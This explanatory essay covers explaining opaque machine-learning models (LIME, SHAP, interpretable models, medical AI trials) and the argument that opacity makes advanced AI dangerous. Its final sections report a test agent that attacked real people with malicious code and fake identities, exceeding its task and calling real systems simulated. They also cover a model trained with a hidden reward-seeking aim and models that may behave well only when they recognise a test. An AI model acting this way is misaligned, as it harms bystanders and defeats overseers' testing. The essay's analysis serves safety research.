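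*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of two especially popular methods for explaining a model's output. LIME makes many altered copies of one case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, giving the copies closest to the original the most influence. The weights in that sum serve as the explanation of the model's output for that case.

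For the XOR network from earlier, such an explanation is correct only near the input it explains. The network outputs 0.4 when both inputs are 0.2 and also when both are 0.8. Near the first point, raising either input raises the output by the same amount, while near the second, raising either input lowers it. LIME would correctly give positive weights in the first case and negative weights in the second, but neither explanation holds for the whole network.

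SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) explains that the features are the players and the prediction is the payout. For each feature, SHAP estimates how much adding it changes the prediction, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. These amounts add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

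The XOR network also shows how this can mislead. For simplicity, we can compare the case where both inputs are 1 with the case where both are 0, instead of with an average. If x1 changes from 0 to 1 first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and x2 then lowers it to 0. In the other order, x2 raises the output and x1 lowers it. Each input's average contribution is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so neither seems to matter, although changing either one back to 0 would change the output to 1.

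*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that SHAP and similar methods can fail to improve on random guessing about how a model behaves. They say that people with a specific question can often do better by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

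These proofs show what can go wrong, and Spieker and colleagues measured how often it does. They changed the feature that an explanation ranked highest, then the one it ranked lowest, and compared the effects on the prediction. For house prices, the lowest-ranked feature mattered at least as much in 6% of cases. For wine quality ratings, it did so in 20% of cases with LIME and 26% with SHAP. A random ranking would fail about half the time, so the explanations carried information but were often wrong.

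Different explanation methods also contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into this problem. They also trained a neural network on seven facts about each defendant in the COMPAS data and compared six methods of explaining its predictions. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods tended to rank the seven facts in opposite orders for some defendants. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things, but a defendant who receives one of these rankings won't know that another method would have given a different one.

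An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about how the model works. ProPublica fitted a formula to the COMPAS scores and reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, after allowing for factors such as age and prior crimes. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all. The COMPAS formula seems to be more complicated than ProPublica's, and race is correlated with age and criminal record, so the race term in ProPublica's formula could be making up for the difference between the two.

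Rudin's dilemma is strongest against explanations that claim to cover a whole model. A bank can tell an applicant, "You would have got the loan if you had owed $1,000 less," and check this exactly by running the model again. The statement is true, but it doesn't replace the model. Unreliable explanations can also help developers find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a system that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" that had nothing to do with either. A developer can confirm a clue like this with further tests, which a defendant usually can't do. (Whether explanations help the people who receive them is a separate question, which other experiments address.)

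A simple model can predict reoffending as well as a complex one but can't accurately explain the complex one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) attributes this to noise in real outcomes, which lets many models fit them about equally well. An already chosen model's outputs contain no such noise, and an explanation has to reproduce all their detail.

### Images, language and agents

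Rudin accepts that "unimaginably complex" neural networks dominate image recognition and language. She attributes this to a lack of noise, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. That explanation fits language less well, because most sentences could continue with many different words. Her argument also requires that simple functions can imitate complex ones, and this requirement probably matters more. A column in a table of court records, such as age or prior arrests, already means something, whereas a single pixel means almost nothing. Nobody has found a short list of rules about pixels that can recognise chairs, or one about words that can write a working program.

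Rudin thinks researchers can build some readability into image models without losing accuracy, for example by having a model compare a new picture with known cases. This would show a doctor which earlier X-ray the model matched to the new one, though not necessarily how it measured the similarity. Even that might expose some serious faults. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that was responding to the word "portable" in the images, which referred to the type of machine rather than the patient's illness.

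OpenAI researchers have tried to make language models easier to read. In an ordinary transformer, almost every neuron in one layer connects to almost every neuron in the next. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The researchers then looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do a simple task, such as closing quoted text in a program with the matching quotation mark. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Switching off only the circuit made the model much worse at the task, which suggests that the model was using it.

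At a given size, models with fewer nonzero weights were worse at predicting text, and the researchers found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The largest Gemma 3 model has hundreds of times that many parameters. The researchers also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary one, with connections that translate between the two, hoping to use the readable models to study the ordinary one.

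A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined whether people can interpret such models one weight at a time. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights were interpretable, far more than in ordinary models. But the models were small, and some were trained only on computer code or simple stories. No one has built a readable model that can hold a conversation or work as an agent as well as the best models of 2026.

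### When opacity is a choice

Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. In the version that *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes, the organisation using the black box would have to prove that no such model exists. This would be very hard, because a failed search may only mean that the analysts weren't good enough. Her weaker proposal, which is more practical, would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For COMPAS, that report would have shown that interpretable methods were about as accurate as the black box.

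The rule would also change who makes money, because a company can charge courts for a secret score but could hardly charge them for three short rules. Readable models can be expensive to develop, too, because analysts have to know the subject and the search for the best model can be enormous. Even for a fairly small dataset, checking every possibility might have taken a modern laptop until the end of the universe. CORELS found its list in under a minute only because its designers had proved that it could skip most of the possibilities.

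Courts, lenders and hospitals that make predictions from tables of data can often choose between an opaque model and a readable one, and they should at least try the readable one first. A company that wants software to write programs or answer questions in ordinary language has no readable alternative of similar ability, but it can still decide which tasks to give that software. For example, if a ten-line points system could score benefit claims as well as a language model, a benefits office could avoid opaque scores by using the points system.

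## Relying on a system without understanding it

If no interpretable model can do a task, an institution can still test an opaque one and rely on its record. Hospitals already rely on medicines this way. Several philosophers think the same standard should apply to AI, so that a good enough record would justify trusting a system nobody can explain. The argument works for many tasks, but only if the tests resemble how the system is later used and someone finds out when it is wrong.

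### Medicines that nobody could explain

The ethicist Alex John London compares opaque AI systems to drugs in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without knowing exactly why it works. The mechanism of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, is also unknown, according to its leaflet. London argues that hospitals should judge a diagnostic system by how accurately it does a specific task, and that giving up accuracy for explanations could harm patients.

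A plausible explanation can also be dangerous. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that patients with extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and that certain drugs suppressed the extra beats, so they expected the drugs to save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took two of these drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. Doctors understood the drugs' effect on the heartbeat, but they needed a trial to discover that the drugs were killing people.

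Many AI studies don't meet the standard set by the comparison with medicines. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, while an AI study often measures only whether the system's answer matches an expert's. The pneumonia network that had probably learned the asthma pattern accurately predicted who would die, but to test it like a drug, researchers would have had to measure what happened when hospitals used it to send low-risk patients home. A developer can also replace a model overnight, while a drug's molecule stays the same from year to year.

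### Computational reliabilism

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), by Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, sets out a theory of knowledge called "computational reliabilism". Under this theory, a person is justified in believing a system's result, even without following the calculation, if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can include checks of the code, comparisons with the real world, tests of whether small changes upset the results, a record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement.

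Durán and Jongsma don't think a reliable result settles what a doctor should do. A system may correctly predict that an operation would probably add a year to a patient's life, but the patient may still prefer to spend their remaining time at home.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, apply similar reasoning to astronomy. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to get the resolution of a telescope as wide as the Earth. But there are so few telescopes that many very different images fit the data, so astronomers have to add assumptions, for example about how smooth the image should be. The analysis is also slow. The famous black hole image published in 2019 used data from 2017, and one published in 2025 used data from 2021. Machine learning could speed this up. Doboszewski and Elder would trust it only where other methods provide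 independent checks, and they see little need to make it explainable where such checks exist.

Independent checks can be hard to find. Astronomers use simulations of hot gas around black holes to interpret their observations, and Doboszewski and Elder argue that nobody fully understands the simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. If two neural networks were trained on the same simulations, both may have learned the same mistake, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right. Doboszewski and Elder therefore worry more about the simulations than about the opacity of the networks.

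### Microsoft's simulated patients

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a test of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system, in *Science*. The system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

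Most medical AI receives all of a patient's symptoms and results at once, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains. MAI-DxO has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe how an earlier version of the study worked:

1. The doctor or AI system reads two or three sentences about a patient from a case in the New England Journal of Medicine.
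2. It asks questions and orders tests. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request.
3. It commits to one diagnosis. Another language model compares this with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale, where 4 means that treatment would stay largely the same. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result. In early trials it returned "not available", which revealed that the test was not on the path to the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but none revealed the diagnosis. The researchers also held back the 56 newest cases during development, partly because a model might have memorised older ones from its training text.

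In that version, MAI-DxO consisted of one language model playing five doctors. One kept a list of the three most likely diseases, another chose tests, and a third argued against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objected to wasteful spending, and a fifth checked the panel's work for consistency. Researchers can read the debate, but written reasoning may leave out what led to an answer. They can still count the correct diagnoses without knowing whether the debate left anything out.

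*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected to the 2025 results because the study had only 21 physicians, all generalists, and did not let them use textbooks or ask colleagues. The 2026 study partly answers this, since references raised the physicians' score by 14 points but still left them far behind the system. However, it compared the system with individual physicians, and a hospital would normally give such a case to a team of specialists.

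With 304 cases, chance could easily move a score of 83% by four points, but that is tiny compared with the gap. It is much less certain that the cases resemble a doctor's ordinary patients, because every case had a diagnosis interesting enough to publish. Many people who see a doctor have nothing seriously wrong, and these cases can't show how often the system would order unnecessary biopsies for them. The gatekeeper also answers in clear clinical language, while a real patient may forget a symptom or be too embarrassed to mention it.

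Another team tested an AI model on real emergency patients, in a study that Science published in April 2026. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the model, a preview version of OpenAI's o1, worked only from written hospital records. When patients first arrived, it reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Later in their care, when more was known, its lead was between 2% and 10%, R&D World reports.

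The lead on real records was much smaller than on Microsoft's simulated cases. The two studies used different systems, and o1 was already old, so the comparison doesn't show how much of MAI-DxO's lead would remain in a hospital. Microsoft plans to test the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to it and physicians will independently evaluate the same patients. For now, there is strong evidence that MAI-DxO can solve difficult written cases, but no direct evidence that patients would be healthier if hospitals used it.

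### Answers that anyone can check

Some answers are easy to check even if they were hard to find. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying the two numbers, and the check works equally well whether the factors came from a neural network, a mathematician or a lucky guess.

Similarly, mathematicians can rely on a proof from a completely opaque network if a proof checker has verified it. In Lean, the best-known checker, a person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the rules. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems with proofs in Lean, and AI systems have since proved much harder theorems this way.

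Someone still has to read the theorem to check that it means what its author intended, because the proof assistant Lean confirms only that it follows from the rules. For example, Lean's ordinary subtraction on the counting numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 gives 0. A person who forgets this can end up with a correct proof of a theorem they didn't intend. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so there is much less to read.

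Programmers can prove properties of software in the same way, for example that a program never divides by zero. But a tax program with that guarantee could still charge everyone too much. And no proof checker can confirm that a claimant should lose their benefits or that a patient has cancer. For decisions like these, people have to rely on the system's track record.

### When a good record stops being a guide

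A test score is an average over the cases in the test. Suppose a model is right about 95% of patients under 65 and 70% of older ones. In a test where nine patients in ten are under 65, it scores 92.5%. In a clinic where nine in ten are older, the same model is right only 72.5% of the time. The clinic could have predicted this drop from separate scores for the two age groups, without any explanation of the model.

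The conditions in which a system is used can change, as well as the patients. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied clinics in Thailand that used a Google system to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as not good enough to grade. The nurses could see from these rejections that something was wrong, but a system that graded the poor photographs anyway would have hidden the problem.

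A model can also get the right answers by using a shortcut that works only where it was trained. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They measured how often a network gave a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. A network trained on X-rays from both places did so 93.1% of the time on new X-rays from those places, but only 81.5% of the time on X-rays from Indiana.

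Part of the reason was that 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others. A program that used only an X-ray's source would have scored 0.861 on the combined data. Networks could identify the source more than 99.9% of the time, so they could easily have used this shortcut. To test this, the researchers made pneumonia ten times as common in the training images from one source as in those from the other. The network's score improved on new images from the same sources, but not on the Indiana images.

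Zech and colleagues found this problem by testing at another hospital, as reliabilists would recommend. But there are countless possible tests, and someone has to choose which to run. Even partial understanding of a model helps with this choice, because someone who suspects that the model recognises the hospital has a reason to test it elsewhere.

The third problem is missing feedback. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but never learns whether the people it rejected would have. If its model wrongly rejects everyone from one town, its record among the people it accepts can still be excellent. The bank could reveal the mistake by lending to a small random sample of rejected applicants, though this would cost money. Hospitals have a similar problem because a missed cancer may not be found for years, and then perhaps at a different hospital. Testing is even harder if a model can detect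 a test and behave differently during it.

### Intellectual debt

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for the gap between having an answer that works and knowing why it works. Like a loan, it lets people benefit from something now and leaves the understanding for later. Refusing a life-saving drug because nobody can explain how it works would be absurd. Zittrain thinks the debt is often worth taking on, but he worries about what happens as such debts accumulate.

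One danger is that people without a theory of why a system works get no warning when an answer is about to stop working. Another comes from how systems affect each other. In 2011 a biologist noticed a used book about flies on sale at Amazon for over $1.7 million. One seller kept setting its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival set its price at 1.27059 times the first seller's, so each round multiplied the prices by about 1.27. At that rate, a $50 book would reach $1.7 million after about 44 rounds.

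Both pricing rules were simple enough to work out from a few days of prices, so the accident wasn't caused by rules too complex to understand. Each seller had a sensible rule but didn't know what the other was doing. Opaque models could make such accidents harder to predict, but a company that understood its own model perfectly would still have to worry about other companies' models.

Zittrain's third worry is that scientists will stop looking for theories if their funders are satisfied with answers alone. He would like a kind of public balance sheet that records where society relies on unexplained answers. He also suggests depositing copies of widely used hidden models and data with academics for study.

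The physicist Mario Krenn, whose programs have designed experiments that no human had thought of, expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, possibly soon. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", as *Media Monitor* reports, and finds it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he thinks new tools, perhaps AI ones, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

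Krenn's objection would stand even if the solutions were always right, because physicists want to understand why an answer is right. Patients mostly want to get better, so a reliable treatment can satisfy them without an explanation. Physicists still use opaque models as instruments, though. According to a review cited by Physics World, measurements of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, would have needed an estimated 15% to 125% more data to reach the same sensitivity without machine learning.

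People may be able to learn from an opaque model. Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters study ideas from AlphaZero, the company's chess program, by solving puzzles instead of reading explanations. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas. It was hard to tell how fully they understood them, and science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle.

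### Is it fair to ask more of machines than of people?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics of AI often apply a double standard. Judges explain their decisions by giving reasons, which may not be the real causes, and aren't expected to describe what happened in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues think AI systems should have to give about the same kind of explanation as people do, and that demanding much more could deprive the public of useful systems.

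Psychologists have good evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed the swap in no more than about a quarter of these rounds. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details found only in the rejected photograph.

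Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that the double standard is sometimes justified. They discuss self-driving cars, where the case for it is strong. If a driver hits a cyclist and says the sun was in her eyes, other people know roughly what happened and what to do about it, because their eyes work the same way. An equally short explanation of a self-driving car's crash would not help its engineers much. They need to know which part of the software failed, since every car of that model may have the same fault.

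An auditor can also test a model in ways that wouldn't work on a judge, such as running the same case a thousand times and changing one fact each time. A judge would remember the case and wonder about the auditor's motives. Because more evidence is available about a model, it makes sense to ask for more. This justifies thorough testing, but it doesn't follow that people must understand how a reliable model reaches its decisions when they don't require this of a less reliable person.

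Zerilli and colleagues' comparison is most convincing when a model would replace a person who makes more mistakes and explains them no better. It is weaker when an institution would use the model to avoid giving reasons, because people would then have nothing to challenge.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Explanations could make opaque systems safer if they helped users recognize and ignore wrong answers. Experiments suggest that they do this less often than one might expect.

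Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran a series of experiments with about 3,800 participants. In the first, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either its formula, with the weight of each fact, or only its prediction. A few apartments were unusual, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model got their prices badly wrong.

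People who could see the two-fact formula were better at predicting what the model would estimate. But they were no better at following the model when it was right, and people who saw a formula were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded participants, so they paid less attention to the unusual apartment. The model itself was readable, so a misleading post-hoc explanation can't account for the result. However, the participants were online workers, and people who sell apartments for a living might have used the formula better.

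In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), 457 US hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with severe breathing problems and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from an ordinary model and others from one that was deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the areas of the chest X-ray behind the prediction. Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

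| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by eleven points, and the explanations recovered about two of them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The explanations should have helped more, because they often highlighted areas irrelevant to the disease. Two thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that AI models could be systematically biased, so better training might improve the result.

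Wood and Rebera argue that people with good character, practical judgement and a minimum of knowledge about a system can use it responsibly even if it is opaque. They think such people notice morally important details that no rule book could list, but they also treat judgement as a finite resource that organisations have to use sparingly. The study of clinicians challenges their argument, because biased predictions made clinicians perform considerably worse despite their years of training in judgement. Wood and Rebera could reply that many of the clinicians lacked the minimum of knowledge, which the study doesn't rule out.

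Language models produce explanations that seem much more convincing than a coloured patch on an X-ray. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a language model. People relied more on the model's answers when they came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

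Sources may have helped because they gave people something to check. *In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps a person verify the answer. A line drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. A highlighted patch on an X-ray shows a doctor where to look, but the doctor still has to work out whether the shadow there is pneumonia.

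## The argument that opacity makes advanced AI dangerous

Nobody can check how a model will behave in a new situation the way they can check a line drawn through a maze. When a model for reading X-rays fails at a new hospital, doctors can discover the failure and stop using the model. But some researchers fear that an advanced AI system could fail in a way that nobody could correct. They blame opacity for much of this danger, because developers who could see what a model was going to do could refuse to release a dangerous one.

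### Two versions of the argument

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei writes that many of the risks of generative AI are "ultimately consequences of this opacity". He compares developing a language model to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but don't choose the structure that results. One of his main worries is that training could produce a model that deceives people or seeks power without anyone having intended it. He also blames opacity for some misuse, because developers have to use trial and error to find the tricks that get dangerous information out of a model.

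Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue along similar lines in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument they share with Amodei has four premises:

1. Training shapes how a model behaves without fixing the aims behind its behaviour.
2. Nobody can read those aims from the model's weights.
3. Tests can't separate a model with good aims from one that behaves well because it recognises the test.
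4. The model could do catastrophic harm.

If all four are true, developers can't rule out a catastrophe. An "aim" here is an outcome that a model's actions tend to bring about in many different situations. The word doesn't imply that the model has feelings.

Amodei treats harmful aims as a serious possibility. He calls the case that models will develop them "vague theoretical arguments" and has some sympathy for both people who find it compelling and people who find it laughable. Yudkowsky and Soares think present methods will produce harmful aims by default, and that a model with such aims that was far more capable than people would kill everyone.

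They also disagree about what understanding would achieve. Amodei hopes for something like a medical scan that would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power. In 2025 he was willing to bet heavily that it would exist within five to ten years, though he feared that very powerful AI would arrive first. He therefore wants more research on interpretability, and export controls on chips to gain time for it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people could see a harmful aim in a model without knowing how to remove it, and they want an international ban on building very powerful AI.

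### Does training fix a model's aims?

The four training cases for the XOR network did not determine its output for any other input. Language models have the same problem on a much larger scale. A model that tries to do what its users want and a model that tries to get a high score may behave identically on every task in training, then differently on a task where the highest-scoring behavior isn't what users want.

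Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar supplied energy. People inherited the taste for sweetness but not the aim of getting energy, so they now make sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy.

Developers have much finer control than natural selection, which is an obvious weakness in the comparison. They can add training against a bad tendency, but only if they notice it. Anthropic found that extra training of this kind made its models less likely to misread evidence in ways that justified what they were already doing, even on a test held back from training.

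Events in July 2026 gave some evidence about what training had produced. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing whether AI agents could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a piece of data. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs.

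Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that it did so to complete its task. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about four other incidents, in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests, and found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, suggest that training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish, though they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. Anthropic looked for a single root cause in its training and didn't find one, and the biased reasoning did not become more common during the training runs it examined.

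This supports a modest version of the premise. Mythos 5 had a strong tendency to finish tasks and too weak a tendency to stay within limits, a combination its developers hadn't intended. The incidents don't show a model with a secret plan, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares mainly fear. Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions. The fake identities provide that evidence for deception, but not for power-seeking.

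### The auditing game

Researchers can now describe what most neurons in some language models respond to, but any aim a model has probably depends on how a great many neurons work together. Nobody knows where in the weights to look for such an aim, or whether every model has aims definite enough to find.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find an aim planted in a language model. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues wrote documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on these documents and then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned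 a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, beyond the specific habits it was trained to show.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the aim was. The three with access to its weights and training data discovered the aim. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

The result is good evidence that access matters, but weaker evidence about how much reading the weights helps. The successful teams could also search the training data, which contained the documents about the invented flaws. Some of them made good use of interpretability tools, but the comparison can't show whether the weights alone would have been enough. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, whereas a real inspector has to decide whether anything is wrong. No team received a harmless model, so the game couldn't measure false alarms.

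Mythos 5 was a harder case, because nobody had planted anything in it. One of the four other incidents also involved Mythos 5, which kept describing the real internet as a simulation while it attacked real systems. In July Anthropic said such incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the exercise. But when researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. By September Anthropic had revised its view, concluding that the model's reasoning had been biased towards calling everything simulated and that the company had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed.

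Anthropic had the weights, a complete record of the run and a good idea of what to look for, but its analysis of the model's internal values only "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements didn't match its internal state. The researchers learned more by changing the evidence and rerunning the model. So for now, the premise about weights holds for the best models, but people can learn something about a model's aims by experimenting on its behaviour.

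### Why good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret

Amodei compares testing a model for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may reveal something, but they are unreliable. Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested.

After the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target. They measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead. When it didn't, they checked its written reasoning for an explanation. In the table, the GPT models come from OpenAI and the rest from Anthropic.

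| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
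| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might attack more often if attacking were easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, since most of its runs hit a length limit before finishing.

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the challenge was a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. This suspicion appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models would behave better outside a test or are only better at recognising one.

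Bad behaviour can be hard to interpret as well. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results it was receiving were fabricated. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and Järviniemi and colleagues think such statements may become more common in later models. GPT-6 Astra may have attacked because it had concluded that nobody could get hurt, as a player might in a video game. But models also make this claim when it is false. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a September 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests) in which OpenAI reported such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal use of a model, where the tasks were real. They recommend that testers take harmful behaviour seriously even if the model writes that it is in a simulation.

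Asking a model what it would be right to do is also a poor test. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 from a point in the July run and added to its notes up to 16 facts showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. As they added facts, the model said more often, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it carry on with the task with the full set of facts, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. After they added a "DO NOT ATTACK" section to the notes, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. Several other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, although for some the gap nearly disappeared when the question was whether the maintainer was real.

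Behavioural tests can still find problems. The simulated challenges revealed the problem with Mythos 5 in most runs. Anthropic's tests before release had missed it, but the company says it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. Mythos 5 rarely suspected that AISI's challenges were testing its alignment, so it may well have passed the earlier tests because they didn't cover this situation, not because it behaved better when it thought it was being tested. Developers can fix such gaps by adding tests, as Anthropic has done, but more tests help less with a model that recognises them.

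Companies may also unintentionally train models to do well on the tests themselves. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether this has happened with companies' published alignment scores, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

### How much a passed test should reassure anyone

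Suppose 5% of the models that a training method produces have harmful aims. A test passes 99% of good models, but it also passes 90% of harmful ones, because they recognise that they are being tested. Out of 10,000 models, 9,405 good ones and 450 harmful ones pass. Passing the test therefore lowers the chance that a model has harmful aims from 5% to 450/9,855, or about 4.6%. If only 25% of harmful models could pass, the chance would fall to about 1.3%.

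| Share of harmful models that pass | Chance of harmful aims after a pass | Chance of harmful aims after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.6% | 34% |
| 25% | 1.3% | 80% |

Tests that can't prove a model safe are still worth running, partly because even the poor test is informative when a model fails it. Passing a test provides much less reassurance. To bring the estimated chance that a model has harmful aims down to one in 10,000, a developer would need a test that only about one harmful model in 500 could pass.

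All these results depend on the 5% starting estimate, which is invented. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares might start at 95%, and a pass on the better test would lower that only to 83%. Someone who starts at one in a million will see little point in the test. "We can't rule out a catastrophe" is true at all three starting points, so a government can't decide from the four premises alone whether to ban a technology or ignore the risk. Amodei makes the related point that opacity also prevents alarmed researchers from finding conclusive evidence that they are right.

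A second test can help a lot if it catches harmful models that the better test missed. Suppose it passes a quarter of those models and 99% of good ones. The chance that a model which passes both tests is harmful is then about 0.3%, down from 1.3% with the better test alone. But if the harmful models passed the better test because they can detect any test, they will all pass the second one too, and the chance stays at 1.3%.

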